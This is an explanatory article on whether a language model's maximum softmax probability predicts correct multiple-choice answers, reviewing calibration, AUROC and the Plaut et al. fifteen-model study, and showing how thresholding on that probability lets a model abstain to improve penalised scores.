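# Maximum softmax probability as a predictor of language-model correctness and abstention

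## How a token probability becomes a confidence score

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, such as "B", the MSP at that token is a natural candidate for a confidence score. The model already computes it, so using it requires no second model or extra training. If the MSP tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, a user can distrust answers with a low MSP, or a program can withhold them, which is called abstention.

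*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, tested whether the MSP is lower on wrong answers. The paper first appeared in February 2024 as *Softmax Probabilities (Mostly) Predict Large Language Model Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A*, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it under its current title in 2025. The final version covers fifteen chat models. Developers make a chat model by training a base model only to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions and converse. The probabilities were far too high, but they still helped predict which answers were correct. Both findings can hold because a confidence score can be "good" in two different senses.

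### From logits to a letter

The prompts in these experiments contain a question with lettered options and an instruction to reply with only the letter and a period. One sample question is how nitrogen can return directly from the atmosphere to the lithosphere, with lightning, cellular respiration, air pollution and condensation as options A to D.

Given the prompt x, the model computes a raw score, or logit, L(y; x) for every token y in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

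P(y | x) = exp(L(y; x)) / Σ exp(L(z; x))

with the sum running over every token z in the vocabulary. Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D are 12, 9, 8 and 7, and everything else in the vocabulary is too low to matter. The probabilities are then about 0.93, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and the MSP is 0.93.

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to all four logits raises the highest from 12 to 17 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. That highest logit, the Max Logit, is an alternative confidence score, and it can rank two answers differently from the MSP. Doubling every logit widens the gaps and, because the exponential grows so fast, raises the MSP from 0.93 to 0.997, though the most probable letter stays the same.

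Plaut and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so the probability of each output token is its MSP. A reply can contain several tokens, each with its own MSP, so their program searched the reply for the first "A.", "B." and so on and recorded the MSP at that letter. About 87% of replies began with a letter and period, and 92% contained one somewhere. If the program found none, it looked for a bare letter. If that search also failed, which happened in 0.4% of cases, it recorded an MSP of zero and marked the answer wrong.

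The resulting number is the probability that the next token is "A", and nothing in the softmax formula makes it the probability that A is *correct*. One has to measure whether the first probability can be used in place of the second, and there are two quite different measurements.

### Calibration and ranking

One might want to take the score at face value. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition that, for every p between 0 and 1,

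P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

So of a hundred answers at 0.8, eighty should be right. No finite test can check this at every exact value of p. Researchers instead sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

calibration error = Σ (n(b) / n) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

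where n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and n the number overall. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. Plaut and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers in each, a sensible choice when most of the scores crowd together near 1.

If a calibrated model answers only when its MSP exceeds 1 − ε, its chance of a wrong answer is at most ε. Setting this cut-off requires no labelled questions.

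The weaker goal, correctness prediction, is for right answers to score higher than wrong ones, whatever the actual scores are. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers that score above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, as the threshold moves through all possible values. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

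Six answers are enough to pull the two measures apart.

| Outcome | MSP | MSP squared | MSP to the 17th power |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| right | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| wrong | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| right | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| wrong | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| wrong | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| **Mean score** | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| **Calibration error, one bin** | 0.45 | 0.41 | under 0.01 |
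| **AUROC** | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Three right and three wrong answers make nine right-wrong pairs. The right answers with MSPs of 0.99 and 0.98 score higher than all three wrong ones. The right answer at 0.95 scores higher than the wrong ones at 0.92 and 0.90 but lower than the one at 0.97. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 89%. However, the model is badly calibrated. Its mean MSP is 0.95 but it is right only half the time, so the calibration error with a single bin is about 0.45.

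Squaring every MSP preserves their order, so the AUROC stays the same, but the calibration error drops to 0.41. Raising them to the 17th power instead brings the mean to 0.50 and the single-bin error almost to zero, again without changing the order. With two bins of three answers each, the error is about 0.05, because gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel. A badly calibrated score can therefore hold a lot of information about which answers are wrong.

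Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a good AUROC. A model that is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer an MSP of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 50% because its right and wrong answers all have the same score. The guarantee above still holds for this model, but only trivially, because with a 10% limit on errors it would abstain on every question.

### Older uses of the score

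Declining to answer when the top probability is low is an old idea in pattern recognition. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting cases and a general relation between a system's error rate and its rejection rate. The much later *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the model that assigns penalties to errors and rejections. In its simplest form, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a smaller penalty d. Answering with probability p of being right has an average penalty of 1 − p, so rejection is better whenever p is below 1 − d. The rule depends on p being calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual probability of being right.

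A neural network's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image classifier of an older design with a 110-layer one. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the deeper network was more accurate but substantially overconfident.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how well the MSP alone distinguished the test examples a trained classifier got right from those it got wrong. The AUROC was 97% on handwritten digits, 93% and 87% on two sets of colour photographs, and 82% on the sentiment of film reviews. The average MSP of the wrong answers on those four tasks was 86%, 80%, 66% and 74%, respectively. A digit classifier given random noise produced a confidence of 91%. Such values are badly misleading if read as literal probabilities,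 but they separated right from wrong answers well enough for Hendrycks and Gimpel to propose the MSP as the baseline for later methods to beat.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) turned the ranking into a working rule, in which the network answers if the MSP clears a threshold and otherwise returns "don't know". Coverage is the share of cases the network answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold normally lowers both. Geifman and El-Yaniv observed that the rule requires a coherent ranking but not absolute probabilities, because the threshold can be chosen by checking which answers above it were right on a labelled sample. Their procedure picks a threshold that keeps the risk below a chosen target with 99.9% probability. On a photograph-classification task, their network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it answered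 everything. With a risk target of 1%, it answered 79% of the held-out images, with an error rate of 0.9%. An overconfident network could still abstain sensibly because the labelled sample replaces the calibration that Chow's rule requires.

### Base models, chat models and a puzzle

There is a decent reason to expect base models to be calibrated. Their training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the next token, and this loss is lowest in expectation exactly when the model's probabilities match the true ones, a standard result that Guo and colleagues cite. If "B" follows a certain kind of exam question 70% of the time in the training text, the model minimises its loss by giving "B" a probability of 0.7. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, likewise argue that a measure of miscalibration they define should be small after pretraining. They also point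 out that a model with no knowledge of the language can get a perfect score on this measure by spreading its probability evenly over all possible texts.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models answered multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks, from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from some harder sets, including TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are meant to be tempting. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and improved again when the prompt included a few solved examples.

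The format mattered a lot. The model had to see all the lettered options before choosing. Without the list, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability between them, and no single number would represent the answer. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. The finding therefore applies to relative choices among concrete options in a favourable format, and does not establish that base models' confidence is a reliable guide to correctness in general.

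Kadavath and colleagues also tried, as "a quick experiment", a chat version of their models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. It looked very miscalibrated. They then divided all the logits by a constant before applying the softmax, an adjustment that goes by the name of temperature. A temperature of 2.5 largely repaired calibration on three separate evaluations. (In the example with logits of 12, 9, 8 and 7, it would bring the MSP down from 0.93 to 0.61.)

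A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's calibration before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, grouped the probabilities the model gave to choices A, B, C and D into bins, and plotted the accuracy within each bin. It described the base model as "highly calibrated", but calibration on the same questions was significantly worse after post-training.

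These models are old now, but the pattern has held up. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of six more recent models on MMLU. All six became more accurate but worse calibrated with chat training.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, chat |
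|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Even if chat training spoils calibration, it need not erase the information about which answers are wrong, as the six-answer example shows. Training might stretch the logits and push every MSP towards 1 while leaving the order of the answers mostly intact, or it might scramble the order. Calibration error does not distinguish between these cases.

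The temperature result favours the stretching explanation. Dividing every logit by 2.5 adds no knowledge about any question, so the information that made the repaired probabilities track accuracy must already have been in the logits. But that result comes from one family of models, and the calibration charts of Kadavath and colleagues pool the probabilities of all the options, as do the GPT-4 plot and the calibration errors in the table above. Pooling can hide a model's inability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the earlier model that gives 0.7 to every letter it chooses also gives 0.1 to each of the three others. If its mistakes fall evenly, each rejected letter is right 10% of the time, and the model sits exactly on the diagonal of a pooled chart even though its MSP is the same for right and wrong answers. Testing whether the information survives chat training requires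 comparing the MSPs of right and wrong answers, using only the letters that chat models choose, in more than one family of models.

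## The fifteen-model test of whether the probability tracks correct answers

Plaut and colleagues made this comparison on ten chat models in February 2024, then expanded the set to fourteen in October 2024 and fifteen in March 2025.

### Models, questions and tests

Thirteen of the models have public weights. Six are Llama models from three generations, and the rest are two Falcon models, two Yi models, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and SOLAR 10.7B. (The number before the B is the size in billions of parameters.) The team compressed each weight to four bits to save computing power, and the runs took about 1,000 GPU-hours. The team ran the other two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, through OpenAI's programming interface, which supplies probabilities but not logits. The interface supplied neither for reasoning models such as o1, so the test excludes them.

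The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA and three other collections. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, HellaSwag asks for the sensible continuation of a passage, and WinoGrande asks which of two nouns or names fills a gap in a sentence. The team drew 6,000 questions at random from each collection, or took all of them where there were fewer (2,590 in ARC-Challenge and 817 in TruthfulQA). Every model answered two phrasings of each of the 21,407 questions, without solved examples, making 642,210 prompts in total. A program then found the answer letter in each reply and recorded its MSP.

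The team deleted a line break from the end of Falcon 7B's prompt because the model often replied with only a period when the line break was there. Such replies are always wrong, so they made the model's wrong answers very easy to detect.

Plaut and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each combination of model, collection, phrasing and confidence score, which gave 150 values for the MSP and 130 for the Max Logit. A model's overall AUROC for each score is the unweighted average of its ten values. They also ran a Mann-Whitney U test for each of the 280 values, which measures how surprising the result would be if the true AUROC were 50%. With so many tests, some would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the team used a cut-off of 0.0001, slightly stricter than the roughly 0.00018 given by dividing 0.05 by 280.

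### How well the MSP ranked answers

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | MSP AUROC | Max Logit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.078 | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.4% | 0.322 | 56.9% | 55.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 43.8% | 0.151 | 59.3% | 54.8% |
| Yi 6B | 53.0% | 0.195 | 66.6% | 60.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 0.384 | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.1% | 0.322 | 69.3% | 63.7% |
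| Llama 3.0 8B | 58.5% | 0.225 | 71.3% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.125 | 72.7% | 67.1% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1% | 0.255 | 59.7% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.221 | 75.6% | n/a |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.298 | 60.2% | 61.2% |
| Yi 34B | 70.1% | 0.115 | 63.8% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78.4% | 0.224 | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.092 | 83.3% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.167 | 84.2% | n/a |

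The MSPs were poorly calibrated. Most models produced MSPs above 0.95 on groups of answers of which only 60% were right. A user who trusted the MSPs to be calibrated and accepted every answer above 0.95 would have seen an error rate far above 5%.

MSP was much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For GPT-4o, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time. For Falcon 7B, this happened 52.5% of the time, barely above chance. The paper's text reports 233 significant results out of 280, but the counts in its table add up to 241. With the Falcon and Llama 2 models excluded, both the text and the table give 197 of 200.

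Those counts show that a signal exists, but they say little about its size. If a score held no information, the AUROC would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√((R + W + 1) / (12 × R × W))

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. With 3,000 of each, that is about 0.75 percentage points, so an AUROC of 53% is already enough to pass the 0.0001 threshold. A score that weak would be of almost no practical use. On the 817 TruthfulQA questions, passing takes about 58%.

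A few of the significant results seem to be in the wrong direction. Both of Yi 34B's Max Logit tests on WinoGrande passed the significance threshold, yet their AUROCs average 50.7%. To be significant, each AUROC must be about three points or more from 50%, so one must be below 50%. In that phrasing, the model's wrong answers tended to have higher logits than its correct ones.

The MSP results were most clearly disappointing for Mixtral and SOLAR, which answered about as many questions correctly as GPT-3.5 Turbo but had MSP AUROCs of around 60%, against its 75.6%. One likely reason is saturation. In the February 2024 version, Plaut and colleagues listed MSPs at three rising percentiles, which were 98.4%, 100% and 100% for Mixtral and 72.8%, 99.2% and 100% for SOLAR. When most scores round to 100%, they can still be ranked, since 0.99999 is above 0.9999, but the order depends on tiny differences.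 The Max Logit, which has no upper limit, ranked SOLAR's answers noticeably better (65.5%) but Mixtral's barely better (61.2%), so saturation is probably not the whole explanation.

The MSP was the better of the two scores for ten of the thirteen open models. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 70B (83.3% versus 67.4%).

The main results held under several changes to the procedure. The two phrasings gave similar figures. The relation between accuracy and AUROC still held when the MSPs of all the tokens in a reply were multiplied together, instead of using only the MSP at the answer letter. But this made some models underconfident, because products of probabilities are smaller. Putting five solved examples in the prompt lowered the AUROCs slightly.

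### Does the ranking improve with capability?

Plaut and colleagues consider the relation between accuracy and AUROC their more exciting result. The correlation is r = 0.81 for the MSP across the fifteen models and r = 0.87 for the Max Logit across the thirteen open ones, both with p below 0.001. With five solved examples, the Max Logit correlation falls to 0.43 and is no longer significant, while the MSP correlation remains significant. The MSP correlation is 0.69 in the text and 0.62 in a figure caption, but only 0.69 fits the stated p-value of under 0.005. Model size predicts the MSP AUROC less well than accuracy does (r = 0.57 among the open models). Plaut and colleagues conclude that the MSP should become a better guide to correctness as models become more capable.

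The correlation is real, but the fifteen models are not all independent cases, since six are Llamas. The correlation is also less consistent between smaller and larger models from the same developer. The AUROC rises with accuracy between the two Falcons, within all three Llama generations and from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. But it falls from Yi 6B to Yi 34B (66.6% to 63.8%) and from Mistral 7B to Mixtral (64.2% to 60.2%), although the larger model is much more accurate in both cases.

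A more basic problem is that lucky guesses limit the AUROC of weak models. A model could answer some four-option questions correctly with high confidence and guess the rest at random, with the same low confidence in every guess. Its confidence would perfectly separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. But some of the guesses would be right by luck, and its confidence could not distinguish them from the wrong ones.

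Suppose it knows 20 answers out of 100. It guesses the other 80 and gets 20 of them right, for an accuracy of 40%. Half of its right answers are known, and these outrank every wrong answer. The other half are lucky guesses, which tie with the wrong answers and count as half a win each. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Now suppose it knows 80 answers. It guesses 20 and gets 5 right, for an accuracy of 85%. Only 5 of its 85 right answers are lucky, and the AUROC is 97%. In general, if K is the share of questions it knows,

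AUROC = (1 + 7K) / (2 + 6K)

So the AUROC rises by 22 points while self-knowledge stays perfect. In the fifteen-model data, it rises by 27 points from Llama 2 7B, which is 40% accurate, to GPT-4o, which is 87% accurate. Some of the reported correlation would appear even if more capable models were no better at recognising their own mistakes.

MMLU allows a rough estimate of how close each model comes to perfect self-knowledge, because all its questions have four options. The table below compares each model's MSP AUROC on MMLU with the AUROC that perfect self-knowledge would give at the same accuracy. The last column shows how much of the distance from 50% to that ceiling the model covered. The paper contains no such calculation, and real knowledge comes in degrees, so the percentages are only indicative.

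| Model | MMLU accuracy | Ceiling | MSP AUROC | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.2% | 75% | 61.7% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 88% | 78.1% | 74% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.2% | 91% | 60.6% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.8% | 96% | 84.1% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 97% | 85.2% | 75% |

Llama 3.1 8B gets 58% of the questions right and GPT-4o gets 84%, but they cover almost the same share. GPT-4o's higher AUROC is about what fewer lucky guesses alone would produce. Llama 2 7B does worse than both even after the adjustment, so some improvement between generations is probably real. Mixtral does worse still, despite being more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B. On this evidence, how a developer trains a model matters at least as much as how many questions the model can answer.

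Researchers who borrow methods from the psychology of human confidence have raised the same objection to the AUROC. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) warns that it mixes task performance with the quality of self-monitoring. In *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue that one can judge how well a system's confidence separates right from wrong answers only relative to how well it does the task. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) tried a measure that divides the information confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. The least accurate model in the comparison scored highest on open-ended questions, so a model can be less accurate than others but better at judging its own answers, at least outside multiple choice.

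Lucky guesses also help explain why the MSP did worst on WinoGrande. Plaut and colleagues give its average AUROC there as 57.9%, but that figure is left over from the fourteen-model version. The fifteen models' results average 59.0%, compared with between 68% and 74% on the other four collections. The team's best guess was that WinoGrande is designed to trick the model. In one question, Neil tells Craig that "he" must look after a child today because one of the two men did so last time, and the model has to pick which man did it last time. Since "he" could be either man, the sentence could puzzle a human too. The team also noted that accuracy on WinoGrande was comparable to accuracy elsewhere, so the questions did not seem harder in general.

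But WinoGrande has only two options, so a random guess is right half the time. A model with 60% accuracy therefore answers only about 20% of the questions without guessing, compared with about 47% if there were four options. Even if its probabilities perfectly separated guesses from other answers, its AUROC would be at most 67% with two options and 89% with four. Much of the shortfall on WinoGrande could come from the number of options alone.

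The ceiling assumes that unsure answers are pure guesses, so a model can exceed it if its unsure answers are worse than guesses. Mistral 7B apparently did so on WinoGrande, with an AUROC of 59.5% at an accuracy of 50.8%. Trick questions could make unsure answers worse than guesses, so the team's explanation may also hold. The strongest models did much better, with Llama 3.1 70B reaching 75.8% and GPT-4o 78.3%.

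### Does calibration stay the same?

Calibration error, by contrast, has almost no correlation with accuracy (r = −0.07, p = 0.81). Plaut and colleagues conclude that one should not expect chat models to become better calibrated as they become more capable.

Fifteen models are too few to support that strong a conclusion. The paper does not give a confidence interval for the correlation, but a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.46. The data are compatible with calibration either improving or worsening substantially as accuracy rises.

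The flat calibration result also depends heavily on the two Falcons. Falcon 7B has the lowest accuracy of all the models but also the lowest calibration error. It was right 29% of the time, close to guessing, and its probabilities were suitably low: with a calibration error of 0.078, its average MSP cannot have been above about 0.37. Recomputing the correlation between accuracy and calibration error from the paper's published figures without the two Falcons gives r of about −0.56, with p just under 0.05. Excluding them lowers the correlation between accuracy and MSP AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.73. Because the choice to leave out the Falcons was made after seeing the data, the new figure doesn't prove that calibration improves with accuracy, but it does show that the claim that it doesn't improve has little support.

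Individual training decisions also seem to affect calibration a great deal. Between Llama 3.0 and 3.1, accuracy rose by only 2 to 4 points, but calibration error fell from 0.225 to 0.125 in the 8B model and from 0.224 to 0.092 in the 70B model.

Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because accuracy affects the calibration error directly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, derive the effect from two imaginary models that behave identically except that one is right more often. Both have an average confidence of μ₁ on their right answers and μ₀ on their wrong ones. If each model is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy a:

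calibration error = aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀ − a = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

The calibration error falls as accuracy rises. If two models average 0.98 confidence on right answers and 0.90 on wrong ones, the one with 50% accuracy has a calibration error of 0.44, and the one with 80% accuracy has an error of 0.16. The second model looks far better calibrated, but it is just as confident as the first when it is wrong.

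Yang and colleagues then looked for the effect in real models by comparing eight pairs, such as the small and large versions of one model or the same model with more and less reasoning, on five question sets. The more accurate model of a pair tended to have the lower calibration error. Across the 40 comparisons, the gap in accuracy and the gap in calibration error had a correlation of −0.67, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.45.

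To remove the effect of accuracy, they repeated the comparisons in three ways. The first keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second reweights the more accurate model's answers until its weighted accuracy matches the other's. If the models are right 80% and 50% of the time, the better model's right answers each get a weight of 0.625 and its wrong answers a weight of 2.5. The third has both models rate the same pool of candidate answers. Of 120 comparisons of calibration error, only 28% kept the same winner under all three controls. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice relative of MMLU, half did. Reversals were much more common when the two models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points.

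These figures do not apply directly to the MSP because Yang and colleagues measured confidence in other ways. They used the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100, the probability of "True" when the model judged its own proposed answer, and the agreement among ten repeated answers, none of which is the probability of the answer letter. However, the derivation applies to any confidence score that meets its conditions, and most of the fifteen chat models were clearly overconfident.

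It also makes the flat correlation harder to interpret. If higher accuracy alone lowers the calibration error, an error that stays level as accuracy rises could mean that the more capable models are more overconfident when they are wrong. If the error falls, as it does when the Falcon models are excluded, that could simply mean that the more capable models are wrong less often. Reweighting the fifteen models' answers to a common accuracy would help distinguish these possibilities, but the published averages are not detailed enough for that.

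## Using the probability to decide when not to answer

To show that the MSP's ranking of answers can be useful in practice, Plaut and colleagues took the replies from their fifteen-model test and replaced each answer with an abstention if the MSP at the answer letter was below a threshold. The prompts never mentioned abstaining, and the replacement rule did not affect what the models generated.

A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. The score is the total divided by the number of questions, times 100. The team used c = 1 (the balanced score) and c = 2 (the conservative score). They included c = 2 because wrong answers often do more harm than right ones do good, as in medical diagnosis.

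The team drew 20 questions at random, chose the threshold that scored best on them, and tested it on the rest. The March 2025 version, the source of the scores below, describes one threshold per model, but its breakdown by question collection seems to use separate thresholds. SOLAR abstains on 0.0% of questions in the main balanced test but on 43.3% of TruthfulQA questions in the breakdown, and a single threshold could not produce both results.

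### The break-even rule

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. On average, giving it earns

p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining earns zero. Answering then has a positive expected score only if p, the probability of being right, is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is one half at c = 1 and two thirds at c = 2. The rule is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + c, so Chow's rejection penalty d is 1/(1 + c).

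With a calibrated model, the MSP is p, so the user can set the threshold at one half or two thirds without labelled questions. This fails with an overconfident model. At c = 2, a user with a threshold of two thirds would accept the answers that had MSPs above 0.95 but were right only 60% of the time, and would lose an average of 0.2 points on each. A better threshold may exist above 0.95, but the user would need labelled questions to find it, and accuracy would have to rise with the MSP.

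The six answers from the earlier example had MSPs of 0.99 (right), 0.98 (right), 0.97 (wrong), 0.95 (right), 0.92 (wrong) and 0.90 (wrong). At c = 2, answering everything earns three points and loses six, for a score of −50. A threshold of two thirds changes nothing, because every MSP is above it. A threshold of 0.94 leaves three right answers and one wrong one, for a score of +17. A threshold of 0.975 leaves only the top two answers, both right, for a score of +33.

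Raising the MSPs to the 17th power made them roughly calibrated, so the two-thirds rule then works directly. Only the top two answers exceed two-thirds (0.84 and 0.71), so the score is again +33. But finding the exponent required knowing which answers were right, so this method also needs labels.

### What abstention gained

The table gives the results for nine of the models, with thresholds on the MSP.

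| Model | Balanced, no abstention | Balanced, with abstention | Abstained | Conservative, no abstention | Conservative, with abstention | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −19.4 | −11.1 | 21.6% | −79.0 | −1.5 | 98.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7 | 16.7 | 38.1% | −31.0 | −5.0 | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 17.0 | 23.5 | 31.2% | −24.4 | 10.3 | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 | 29.6 | 40.8% | −11.5 | 18.0 | 58.2% |
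| SOLAR 10.7B | 34.2 | 34.2 | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.7 | 5.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.0 | 38.0 | 15.3% | 2.5 | 27.9 | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 0.0% | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.6 | 62.8 | 15.6% | 42.5 | 52.0 | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 73.5 | 2.2% | 59.9 | 61.4 | 2.2% |

Abstention raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's conservative score by 25 points, but it also removed many right answers. Without abstention, the model gave about 67 right and 33 wrong answers per 100 questions. Based on the score and abstention rate, about 46 right and 9 wrong answers remained with the threshold. The threshold therefore removed almost three quarters of the errors and a third of the right answers. Among the questions the model still answered, the error rate fell from 33% to 16%.

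Withholding a wrong answer avoids a penalty of c points, while withholding a right one loses a point. Abstention therefore raises the score if wrong answers make up more than 1/(1 + c) of those withheld, which is half at c = 1 and a third at c = 2. Wrong answers made up about 52% of those withheld for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Llama 3.0 70B the share was about 42%, which is below half but above a third, and the conservative score (c = 2) rose from 35.2 to 46.5.

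The same rule explains why GPT-4o's balanced score barely moved. It was right on 87% of questions, and at c = 1 abstention helps only with answers that are more likely wrong than right. Most of GPT-4o's wrong answers were evidently mixed in with a larger number of right answers at similar MSPs, so withholding them all together would have lowered the score. Using half of all the questions to choose the threshold raised the balanced score only to 73.9, so a better threshold would not have helped much.

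The large gains for weak models are mostly a result of using always answering as the baseline. A program that never answers scores zero, which is higher than the conservative scores of Mistral 7B (−5.0), Llama 2 7B and both Falcon models. Across all fifteen models, abstention raised the conservative score by an average of 32 points over always answering, but by only about 6 points over the better of always answering and never answering. Most of the apparent improvement came from models that would have scored higher by never answering than by always answering.

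Abstention can also lower a score. Plaut and colleagues report that abstaining matched or beat always answering with one exception, a 0.3-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B with the Max Logit. Their table shows two more drops, also with the Max Logit. Mixtral's balanced score fell from 38.1 to 34.2, and Llama 3.1 70B's conservative score fell from 42.5 to 41.1.

The breakdown by collection shows larger losses, including some with the MSP. On ARC-Challenge, Mistral 7B withheld 37.2% of its answers and its balanced score fell from 41.3 to 35.4. About 42% of the withheld answers were wrong, and at c = 1 abstaining raises the score only if more than half are. The same abstentions raised its conservative score from 12.0 to 21.8, because that score improves when more than a third of the withheld answers are wrong.

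### How good is a threshold from 20 questions?

Plaut and colleagues also chose thresholds from 10 questions and from half of all the questions. They report that 20 questions did almost as well as half the data, and that 10 did much worse. That matches the Max Logit results, where the conservative score averaged 6.6 with 10 questions, 11.6 with 20 and 12.7 with half the data. But the MSP averaged 14.5, 16.2 and 18.7, so it improved more between 20 questions and half the data than between 10 and 20.

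Individual models varied more.

| Model | Conservative score, 10 questions | 20 questions | Half the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −6.8 | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.4 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Yi 34B | 14.3 | 14.2 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 61.4 | 66.1 |

GPT-4o did better with 10 questions than with 20, which can only be luck. It gets about 13% of questions wrong, so a sample of 20 contains two or three errors on average, and the threshold depends on where those few fall. About 6% of such samples would contain no errors, and the best policy on those is to answer everything. GPT-4o gained 6 points from abstention when the threshold was chosen using half the data, compared with 1.5 when it was chosen using 20 questions. The poor result in the main table was therefore mostly due to the threshold, not the MSP. For Mistral 7B, using more data led to a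 score of zero, which suggests that no MSP threshold picked out a worthwhile set of answers that were right more than two thirds of the time.

Plaut and colleagues call the experiment "a simple proof of concept" and describe their main contribution as scientific rather than methodological. They list the need for labelled data as a limitation and warn readers not to assume that the method will work as well on realistic queries. The experiment succeeds as a proof of concept because a badly calibrated score improved decisions for most of the stronger models. Using the method in practice would require more than 20 labelled questions, especially for an accurate model, because its errors are rare.

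### Training a model to abstain

A developer could instead train the model to say that it doesn't know. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares such training with thresholding on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions with free-form answers. One of the training methods, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with the balanced score as the reward, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

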